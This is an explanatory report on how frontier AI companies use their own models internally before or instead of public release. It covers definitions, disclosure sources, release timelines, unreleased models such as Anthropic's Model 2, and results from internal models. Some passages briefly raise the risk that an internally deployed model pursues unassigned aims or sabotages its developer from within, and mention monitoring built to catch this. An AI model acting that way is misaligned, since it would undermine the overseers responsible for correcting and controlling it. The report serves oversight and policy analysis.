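# How Frontier AI Developers Use Their Own Models Before Release: The Public Record

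## What is internal use, and how does the public learn of it?

Internal use is the use of an AI model by the staff or software systems of the company that made it, whether or not anyone outside the company can also use it. The companies covered here are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Their engineers and researchers use models to write code, help with experiments and produce training data for later models. They usually start using a model before customers do, and some models are never released to customers.

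Most products become dangerous when they are sold, and safety testing focuses on that point. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), a short essay from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explains why AI may differ. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and employees can misuse it. A model acting on its own inside the company may also pursue aims that nobody gave it, and testing it after staff have started using it is too late to prevent that. METR also objects that developers build models in secret and announce them only on release, which exposes the public to risks it doesn't know about.

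### From training run to general release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjusts it until it behaves as a useful assistant (post-training). According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, the company trained it on material from the public web, on datasets that were not all public, and on artificial data that other models had produced. Older models therefore contribute to a new one from the start of its training.

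During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals. These early versions are called checkpoints, or "snapshots" at Anthropic, and researchers test and compare them. Some are "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, so researchers can use them to measure everything the model can do. Companies often use such versions in research, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a study of American and European rules.

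Next, people across the company use an early version, or the finished model, for their ordinary work. Kwon and Casper place the boundary between development and internal deployment here. In development people are still building the system, while in internal deployment it performs tasks and produces value, though only for its maker. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, similarly separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with precautions for each. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, tests their alignment and watches their behaviour closely once staff use them, and guards against misuse at scale after release.

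In practice, the boundary between testing a model and using it internally is not sharp. A researcher who tests a checkpoint by having it fix a real fault in the company's code is arguably doing both. Kwon and Casper note that an internal system has no customers who need a stable version, so its developers can keep changing it while colleagues work with it. A company can also withdraw a model after internal use has begun. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had missed.

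Before general release, or instead of it, a developer may give early access to chosen outsiders, whom Google often calls trusted testers. General release is the last stage, when any customer can use the model. Many models never reach it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026 and later to a small group of partners, but not to the general public. Other models are never shared outside the developer. Anthropic told Axios that, as a standard part of its research, it trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

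### Unreleased models, unreleased tools and ordinary products

When a company mentions that its engineers work with "internal AI", the phrase can cover quite different situations, and they support different conclusions.

The engineers may have an unreleased model, meaning a trained model, or an early version of one, that customers and the public cannot generally get. Outsiders cannot test it, so they learn about its abilities from the developer or from someone the developer gave access to it. Developers do not always use an unreleased model heavily. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, noted that Anthropic's August 2026 report covered two internal models, and that the company did not expect to deploy the first widely even among its own staff.

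Staff may also use an unreleased tool built on a model that anyone can buy. Anthropic's staff used Claude Code, a coding agent (a program in which a model reads files, writes code and runs commands over many steps with little human input), before the company offered it to customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety research group Apollo Research, describes an older case in which Meta used a tool called TestGen-LLM only on its Instagram and Facebook platforms. The only private parts of such a tool may be the instructions, the connections to company systems and the permissions that surround the model, so even a year of staff use is not evidence that the model itself was unreleased.

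Finally, they may use the same product as everyone else. Even then, a company can give the model permissions internally that it would never grant elsewhere. Kwon and Casper list access to proprietary code, the right to change experimental code, and the ability to launch training runs. A model that is harmless enough in a customer's hands could do much more damage with those permissions, which is why some researchers don't treat internal deployment as a matter of secrecy alone.

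### Two definitions of internal deployment

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues defined internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". This exclusivity concerns them when a system is highly advanced, because outsiders cannot examine the system and so cannot confidently estimate its uses and risks.

A year later, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejected that restriction. It defines an internally deployed model as one that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", whether or not customers can buy the same model. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the developer's research, development or operating infrastructure. The paper lists AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research,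 and maintaining the core systems on which the company builds and runs its models.

Whether Claude Opus 4.6 still counted as internally deployed in February 2026 depends on the definition. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as its most capable model and the one its staff used most. They used it heavily for coding and generating data, and also for model training and security. Staff had access first, but the model was also on sale by the time of the report. Its internal deployment had therefore ended under Stix and colleagues' definition, which excludes models available to outsiders, but was continuing under Charnock and colleagues' definition. An inventory based on the narrower definition would have left out the model at the centre of Anthropic's analysis of how an AI might sabotage the company from within.

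Charnock and colleagues have the stronger argument about how much a company depends on its own models and what keeps those models in check. They concede that exclusivity still matters when assessing how far a company has moved ahead of what the public can see. They would reserve the term "unreleased models" for that case, and they note that outsiders will find it especially hard to judge what such a model can do, and therefore what a thief could do with it.

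Their own definition also has a smaller gap. It excludes a company lawyer's use of an unreleased model to draft contracts, because that is not a privileged task. They respond that a model available only to its developer will very likely do privileged work as well, and so will be counted anyway. The phrase "internal use" covers the lawyer's work as well as the engineer's.

### What stands behind each kind of source

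Once a product is on sale, users, researchers, journalists and competitors all examine it. A model inside a company gets no such scrutiny, as Kwon and Casper stress, and outsiders learn of it mainly when the company chooses to tell them. The weight a disclosure deserves therefore depends largely on the consequences the company would face if the disclosure were wrong, and on whether anyone could find out.

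Securities filings rank first by that test. A company that sells shares to the public, and the executives who sign its filings, can face lawsuits and penalties for materially false statements in them. If a filing gives the share of new code that AI writes, a reader can be fairly sure that the company has such a figure and that its lawyers accepted its publication. The figure may still be a poor measure, because the company chooses how to count. Filings are also written for investors, who seldom need to know which model checkpoint engineers were using at a given time.

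Legally required reports carry similar weight, but the public sees little of them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act has a similar provision. Both sets are confidential, and Kwon and Casper found that neither law gives the state the underlying test data or sets up any independent check. In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for reports on how a developer has used a model, including to develop and evaluate other models, and the full documents go to regulators.

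SB 53 does require developers to publish a framework describing how they manage such risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one such document, and explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A framework is good evidence of what a company has committed to do, but it doesn't show whether the company did it for a given model in a given week.

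System cards and risk reports are the richest public sources on internal use. A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, usually at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gives the results of tests on subjects such as biological weapons and automated AI research. The company ran these tests itself before deployment, but the account is formal and dated, and outsiders can repeat some of the tests once the model is on sale. System cards are tied to releases, however, and Charnock and colleagues warn that uses which lead to no particular product, such as continuing research or the evaluation of other models, may go unreported if developers disclose internal use only through system cards.

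Anthropic's risk reports assess the dangers from all its relevant models together, including some that it runs only internally. The company published the first under its current policy in February 2026 and expected to issue one every three to six months. Each report also covers the protections around the models and gives an overall judgement on each kind of catastrophic risk. The public version is incomplete. Anthropic says in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a supplement on Mythos Preview, that it cut passages that might help someone misuse a model or would reveal commercial secrets. Its technical staff can read the full text, and it promised the same access to some outside reviewers, whom it would ask whether the cuts were appropriate.

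Those reviewers are useful because a long and candid report can still be poorly argued. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its finding on automated research. Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey about use of the model, which had too few respondents and questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR disputed the reasoning but did not show that the risk was higher.

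A company can also be mistaken about its own practices. Anthropic's February report listed real-time filters among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a later Anthropic report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 those filters had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but readers in February could not have known that the report needed one.

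Some outside assessors now gather evidence firsthand. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR report of May 2026 for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors who will work in a secure environment at the company. Such access makes claims about what the assessors examine more credible, but it does not extend to the rest of the company and so far depends on the developer's consent.

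Company posts rank lower as evidence because they follow no fixed form and the company chooses what to write about and when. They can still be very informative, particularly when they disclose something against the company's interest. OpenAI's account of the pause is credible because the company had little to gain from announcing that staff had run into failures its tests did not catch. Such a post establishes that something happened, but not how often similar things happen without the company posting about them.

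Executives' remarks are weaker evidence still, since they tend to be short, unscripted and imprecise. Stix and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicting in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By January 2026, Kwon and Casper were citing him for the factual claim that AI generated roughly 90% of Anthropic's own code. Neither paper defines what counts as AI-written code. Such remarks are reliable evidence of what a company's leaders want or expect, but they need support from other sources to serve as measurements.

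A press report is about as reliable as its sources. When Axios wrote about Model 2, it quoted a published report and a company statement. A report that rests on unnamed staff belongs at the bottom of the ranking, because readers can't judge what the speakers know or why they are talking. It may still be the first or only sign of something a company has not announced. In 2023 a journalist quoted an Anthropic employee as saying that the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022", half a year before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues include the remark in their short list of public evidence on internal deployment. The remark makes it plausible that such a model existed that early, but it comes with no test results, and "as capable" is very vague.

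## How long have major models stayed inside before release?

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before customers could use it. These periods have different start and end points, so they can't be compared directly. Outsiders can't calculate the same period for both models, because OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't give the date staff began using GPT-4 and Anthropic's account of its release decision doesn't give the date Mythos Preview's training ended.

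Four dates would establish how long a model stayed inside the company before release: when training ended, when staff first used the model, when the company announced it, and when any customer could first get it. All four are public for hardly any model. The table gives the available dates for some of the best-known models and the interval that can be calculated from them. A dash marks a missing date.

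| Model | Training ended | First staff use | Announced | General access | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version (OpenAI) | – | – | Early 2019 | 5 November 2019 | About nine months, announcement to access |
| LaMDA (Google) | – | – | May 2021 | March 2023, as a smaller version inside Bard | About 22 months, announcement to access |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | Spring 2022 | 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | Nine months to a year, training to access |
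| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | Before launch | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023, for paying subscribers | About seven months, training to access |
| o1 (OpenAI) | – | – | September 2024 | September 2024, as a preview | None |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | – | – | 20 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | 42 days, announcement to access |
| o3 (OpenAI) | – | – | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days, announcement to access |
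| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | – | – | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | – | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Never; chosen partners from 7 April | 42 days, staff use to announcement |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | – | Before launch | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | None |

### Which dates to count from

When a model's time inside the company starts and ends depends on which of the dangers METR raised is being considered. For theft, the period starts no later than the end of training. For misuse by employees, it starts when staff get access. For public ignorance, it ends when the model is announced, even if nobody outside the company can use it for months afterwards.

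"End of training" is also an imprecise term. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022, but the company kept adjusting the model until launch. The card compares an early version, which had few safeguards, with the released version. OpenAI ran internal attacks on the released version on 10 March 2023, four days before launch. That version was also better at solving problems than the ones outside testers had tried. Seven months is a fair measure of how long OpenAI had a model of roughly GPT-4's ability before launch, but too long for the exact model that customers received.

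Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024. The wait between training and release was about two to five months if he meant the first version, or six to nine if he meant the second.

General access can be partial too. On GPT-4's first day, paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it up to a limit, while developers joined a waiting list. Only one partner had access to the model's ability to read images.

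### GPT-2, LaMDA and the first Claude

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in early 2019 and at first released only a small version. It withheld the largest, citing "concerns about malicious applications", as quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). It then released larger versions in stages. Six months after the announcement, OpenAI planned to release the largest within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the version then available changed its mind.

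By November other groups had released models larger than GPT-2, which weakened the case for waiting. OpenAI had kept to its schedule anyway to give other researchers a complete example of a staged release, so the last part of the delay was more a demonstration than a precaution. The delay is also weak evidence about internal use, because the public could read about GPT-2 throughout and OpenAI's explanations concern publication rather than how staff were using the model.

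Google kept LaMDA, a model built for conversation, internal for longer. It presented LaMDA at its developer conference in May 2021 and said it was still working on accuracy and safety. Staff could talk to the model, and in June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer testing it, made headlines by saying that it was sentient. That August, Google gave small groups of outsiders limited demonstrations. In March 2023, almost four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google opened its Bard chatbot to the public, initially running on a smaller version of LaMDA. The timing suggests that ChatGPT's success ended the delay, but it doesn't show how much longer Google would otherwise have waited.

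Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. By its own account, it chose to use the model for safety research instead of offering it to the public, and began to deploy it once publicly available systems had come closer to it. This is consistent with its general position at the time. In a statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic wrote that it might prefer AI progress to be slow enough for society to manage the change. But this explanation flatters the company, and an unfinished product would have caused the same delay. The case is relevant because Anthropic says it used the model while withholding it from the public, which OpenAI did not say of GPT-2.

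### What OpenAI did with GPT-4 before launch

GPT-4 is the best-documented early case. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it had been using the model internally, "with great impact", in customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, but it gave no figures. Staff also used GPT-4 to help people judge the output of other AI systems.

OpenAI also used GPT-4 in the model's own development. An earlier version judged whether answers to risky requests stayed within the rules, and OpenAI used those judgements as a reward signal to further train the version it later released.

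OpenAI said that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launching GPT-4. The exact figure is uncertain, because a reference page titled *GPT 4* quotes OpenAI's paper on the model as saying eight months, while the period from August to the announcement on 14 March is about seven. The programmer Willison also records the March date on his blog. OpenAI noted that some of its safety work started even earlier, on checkpoints from before the end of training.

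OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and engaged more than 50, in fields from cybersecurity to biological risk. It reported that GPT-4 answered forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the previous model. That comparison is between two generations, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the months of work before release. The comparison of early and final versions of GPT-4 is better evidence. OpenAI found the final version much safer in most cases, but its published examples were hand-picked.

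Fortune (2023) described the six months as fine-tuning for "safety and ease-of-use". OpenAI did not divide the time between the two, and they are hard to separate in practice, because training a model to follow instructions improves the product and also makes the model easier to control.

OpenAI said it took six months partly because it feared that a launch would set off a race in which developers cut corners on safety. It then asked forecasters how different launch plans would affect such a race, and they predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would slow it. OpenAI still released the model in March, saying that it was balancing risk against useful applications and what it could learn from public use.

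There is less evidence that limited computing power delayed the release. OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained" at launch, which explains why it capped usage and admitted developers gradually, but it did not say that a shortage of chips had kept the model internal.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

o1, the first of OpenAI's models trained to reason at length before answering, may have had a longer internal life than GPT-4. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote that OpenAI had kept o1 secret for ten months. His count starts in November 2023, when reports appeared of an OpenAI project called Q*, and ends with o1's release in September 2024.

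The Q* reports are a weak basis for estimating how long OpenAI had o1 before releasing it. Q* may have been a research method or an early prototype, and the reports can't establish that staff had anything like the finished model. Ten months is a reasonable estimate of how long OpenAI had known that the approach was promising, but it isn't comparable to GPT-4's seven months, which is how long the trained model existed before release.

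OpenAI announced its next models, o3 and o3-mini, on 20 December 2024, before it was ready to release them. It said that safety testing would follow, with outside researchers taking part. The research group Epoch AI dates the release of o3-mini to 31 January 2025, 42 days later. Mythos Preview also has a 42-day interval, but the public didn't know about that model during those days, whereas o3-mini had been announced and was awaiting release. The two o3-mini dates don't show how long OpenAI's staff had been using the model before December.

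For most models released in 2025 and 2026, only the release date is easy to find. A later Epoch AI table dates Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 19 May 2026, with columns for release and publication but none for the end of training or first staff use. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also lists all Claude models by release date. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen noted that many models had outside testing before release but no published duration. GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025, but that date does not show how long the model stayed internal, and the record is no better for recent models from Google, Meta and xAI.

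### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the only case in the table with an exact date for staff access. Anthropic saw early signs in training that the model would be unusually capable, and opened an early version to staff on 24 February 2026 after a 24-hour review. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided to offer it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, and announced it on 7 April.

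*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the internal period at "at least six weeks", which matches the 42 days. Buck's post says one month, which is too short. Both the 42-day and six-week figures count from a version that was still changing, and the model already existed in some form before staff got it. Counting from the date Anthropic finished the version it gave to partners would give a smaller number.

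Anthropic wrote that it withheld the model mainly because, if anyone could buy access, attackers could use the same skills that defenders wanted. It added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, had not required the decision. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, approved of the decision but found it alarming that the policy had not caught the problem. He accepted Anthropic's account because security firms and large technology companies had joined the programme, and a bluff would soon have backfired. His argument is good evidence of the model's hacking ability but is less helpful on timing, because Anthropic's account of the decision does not show how the six weeks were split among testing, improving the model and arranging access for partners.

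Mowshowitz also called Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 to be initially withheld from the public entirely, which isn't quite right. OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 immediately, and Google demonstrated LaMDA publicly well before outsiders could try it.

Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, and offered Mythos Preview users an upgrade to Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed the speed of this release, which came less than three months after the company had judged no existing safeguards sufficient. The public gained access to a model of this class 105 days after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. Although this figure spans two different models, it is arguably the more useful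 measure of how far ahead of the public Anthropic's staff were.

Anthropic attributed the change to new safeguards. Separate AI systems check requests to Fable 5 and pass those about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company admitted that, to release the model soon, it had made these filters too broad and they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic accepted a worse product to shorten the delay, which suggests that developers do not always keep models inside until they are finished.

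Computing capacity limited access after the launch. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay for their use, and said it would restore the model to those plans when it had the capacity. Anthropic's launch page also carries notices of a temporary suspension of all access and of the model's later return. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card, the suspension began on 12 June and followed a US export-control directive.

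### Have the waits become shorter?

Only the time from training to release can be compared across the years, and only roughly. It was nine months to a year for the first Claude and about seven months for GPT-4. There is no direct figure for Fable 5, but Anthropic's statements suggest an upper limit. On 7 April, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its most capable model to date. In June, it called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained, modestly ahead of Mythos Preview on tests of autonomous work. If the April statement covered every model that had finished training, Mythos 5 finished training after that date, and Anthropic released it to the public as Fable 5 within nine weeks. This is an estimate, because the April statement may have left out a model that Anthropic was still evaluating. Staff may also have used early versions before training ended. Anthropic reported "extensive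 internal use" before release but gave no start date.

Buck thinks competition has shortened the wait before release. In his view, companies now release models fairly soon after finishing training and evaluation, and OpenAI probably could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. Epoch AI's figures make this plausible. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. With a gap that short, a company that waited seven months would risk launching a model that free alternatives had already matched.

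Buck also estimated that working inside a leading AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. His guess covers everything an insider learns, including safety techniques and company attitudes, so it should not be used to estimate how long models stay internal before release. He expects the advantage to shrink at first and perhaps grow later. A company whose models sped up its own research might get so far ahead that it felt little pressure to release them.

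The other intervals show no clear trend. Time from announcement to access depends mostly on whether a company chooses to announce early, which is why the intervals for LaMDA and o3-mini differ so much. For time from first staff use to announcement, the table has only one exact value, 42 days for Mythos Preview. Maheshwari and colleagues say that companies generally use new models internally for "weeks or months" before a possible release, and the published dates don't support a more precise estimate. Finding a trend would require OpenAI, Google and the others to publish the day staff first got each model, as Anthropic did once.

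Safety problems can also lengthen the wait. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks while it built new monitoring. Most of that training later resumed. The pause's effect on any release date is not documented.

Even proof that the average wait before release has fallen would be weak evidence about how long developers hold back the most sensitive abilities. The public got Fable 5 on the day Anthropic announced it, while the same model without its hacking safeguards went only to selected partners. Models with no planned release, such as Anthropic's Model 2, which Axios reported on in August 2026, have no end date to count to. An average over released models leaves them out, which makes the typical wait look shorter than it is.

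## Which models do developers use but not release?

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed two unreleased models, which it called Model 1 and Model 2. The report covers the company's models and practices as of 15 July. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic described Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", which was then the strongest model it offered to any customer. According to Axios, the company had no current plans to release Model 2.

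Staff nevertheless used Model 2 heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out with little supervision. That makes it an internal-only model, one that its developer uses but doesn't plan to release. Anthropic had described similar staff use of Mythos Preview in April, but it had also shared that model with partner companies, which could form their own view of it. Model 2 was for internal use only, so the public has to rely mostly on Anthropic's account.

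### How much better is Model 2?

According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, a test that Anthropic built from its own engineering problems, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Each problem is a fault that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. The model gets a copy of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from before the answer appeared in them, and has to find the root cause. Another model grades its answer against the cause that the engineers identified.

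Anthropic uses CoBench to help judge how close its models are to replacing its research staff. Its older tests of research skill had stopped showing improvements, so CoBench now matters more. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that a model able to replace those staff fully should score at least 85%, and possibly much higher. CoBench tests only the diagnosis of faults, so a model could score 85% and still be poor at choosing a research question. Model 2's score of 62.8% does not mean that it could do 62.8% of a researcher's job.

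The raw scores probably exaggerate Model 2's lead. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which lowers that model's score and leaves problems on which models differ more. The comparison with Mythos 5 is weak for a different reason, because Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points below Mythos Preview despite being newer and slightly ahead on other measures. Similarly, in September Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, even though Anthropic staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. One possible explanation was that Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations on the same budget, so a gap of a few points may reflect how a model works through problems.

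Model 2's lead almost disappears on Anthropic's general capability index (AECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equated to about a month of progress. By comparison, *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, estimated from Anthropic's chart that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6.

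A lead of 1.5 points is also small compared with the uncertainty in the index. In September, Anthropic put Mythos 5 at 159.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 156.3 to 165.5. Errors shared by all the models partly cancel in a comparison, so Model 2 may well have been better, but the index alone isn't enough to establish that.

By the time the public heard of Model 2 in mid-August, customers could already buy a model that scored close to it on the index. Anthropic released Opus 5 in late July, and thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* gives its score as 162.1, about a point above Fable 5, the public form of Mythos 5. Leads on the index are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic recalculates all the scores whenever it adds models. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to the public as Fable 5.1 on 1 September, had a larger lead over Mythos 5 than Model 2 did.

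thezvi suspected that the index underrated Model 2 because Anthropic had not given it the full range of skills that a product needs. He also presumed that, for internal purposes, it was several releases ahead of Mythos 5. His evidence was that Anthropic had compared the improvement with the large jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but the company made that comparison in order to say that Model 2 was a smaller step. Anthropic's own phrase, a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, fits the scores better.

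### Why did Anthropic keep Model 2 internal?

Anthropic says Model 2 is one of its many exploratory versions. That explains why the model exists, but not why staff used it so heavily or why it wasn't available to customers. Once engineers rely on a model for coding and data generation, it is part of the company's operations, whatever it was trained for.

thezvi suggested that Model 2 might be unreleased because it is highly specialised for internal tasks, or because releasing it could do too much harm or help competitors move faster. He added that relatively few customers had adopted Fable 5, which he saw as a further reason to hold back a stronger model.

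A summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) states as fact that Anthropic will not release Model 2 because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. The summary is labeled as AI-generated, and Anthropic gave Axios no such reason. The error probably arose because Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the Risk Report, citing recent security incidents. That rating concerned Anthropic's models in general and was not an explanation for withholding Model 2.

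Specialisation fits the scores best, because Model 2 did much better on Anthropic's own engineering problems but hardly better in general. Releasing a model also takes testing, safeguards and computing capacity, which may not have seemed worthwhile with Opus 5 about to go on sale. The danger explanation is harder to reconcile with the release of Fable 5.1 a few weeks later. Anthropic said Fable 5.1 had the strongest hacking abilities of any model it had released, and relied on safeguards to contain them. Model 2 may still have been unusually good at one dangerous thing, which an overall score would not show.

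Model 2 does not seem to have been an early version of the next product, Mythos 5.1. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) called both internal models successors to Mythos 5, but the September system card states that Mythos 5.1 is a different model from either and repeats that Anthropic has no plans to release them.

Some critics were more concerned that Anthropic was using Model 2 than about why it had withheld the model. OpenAI was then delaying its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. ChrisGPT, an AI analyst, told Axios that if other companies slowed down while Anthropic made no commitment to pause internally, Anthropic would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first. The objection has force because a company that keeps a model to itself also keeps all of the model's benefit to research. But for Model 2, that benefit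 was probably modest because customers soon had comparable models.

### Models that teach other models

Model 2's most consequential use may be generating data, which SiliconANGLE specified was for training AI. Even if it never goes on sale, a model used this way can shape products that millions of people use. Like Mythos Preview, Fable 5.1 was trained partly on other models' output, but Anthropic's account of the training data doesn't name those models, so readers can't tell whether Model 2 was one of them.

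Meta was more open about Llama 4 Behemoth. In April 2025 it released two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, and announced that Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), was still in training. Meta had already used Behemoth to teach Maverick through distillation. A model normally learns by predicting the next piece of a text and comparing its prediction with what actually follows. In distillation, the smaller model also learns to match the probabilities that the larger one assigns to every possible next piece. It therefore also learns which other continuations are plausible, and so learns more from the same text.

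Meta presented Behemoth as a future release, so it was not yet an internal-only model. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta never released it. Meta had already used the unfinished model as a teacher, and its value in that role did not depend on whether it became a good product.

The evidence that Anthropic did something similar is much weaker. In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and had chosen not to release it. According to the firm, Anthropic instead used the model to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers during training. The firm argued that a large model costs more per answer, so if a smaller one can learn most of its abilities, the developer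 earns more by selling the smaller one.

In his January 2025 essay on export controls, Dario Amodei denied that a larger or more expensive model had played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He had some incentive to say so, because the essay also argued that Sonnet had been cheap to train, and using an expensive unreleased model to train it would have undermined that argument. But his denial deserves more weight than a claim whose sources the public can't check, because it was specific, he made it under his own name, and many of his employees would have known if it was false.

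Amodei's denial contradicts only the story's central claim, that a larger unreleased model taught Sonnet, and nobody has published evidence that would establish that claim. Part of the story could still be true. Anthropic had announced Claude 3.5 Opus for release in 2024 and never released it, so the company may well have trained such a model and kept it. The denial also doesn't rule out that models of Sonnet's size or smaller taught Sonnet.

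### Unreleased models known by their results

The public learned of some unreleased models because they solved a hard problem. Mathematics suits this kind of disclosure because experts can check a proof without access to the model that found it.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42. Former medallists graded the answers of OpenAI's model, while the contest's coordinators graded Google's. OpenAI called its model experimental and said it didn't plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5, which it launched less than three weeks later, was a different model.

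Google released a faster version of its model to subscribers on 1 August, but that version reached only the bronze standard in Google's own tests. Google gave the version that had earned gold to a small group of mathematicians. A release under the same name is therefore not good evidence that the public has the model the company used.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an open problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

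The pace increased that autumn. In early October, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published faster methods for two standard problems, refuting long-held assumptions about how quickly a computer could solve them. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. On 26 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem takes exponentially longer to solve as it grows. Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

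In November, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, cites the proof and an OpenAI model that helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems as public displays of what unreleased models can do. At the end of November, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, a form of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

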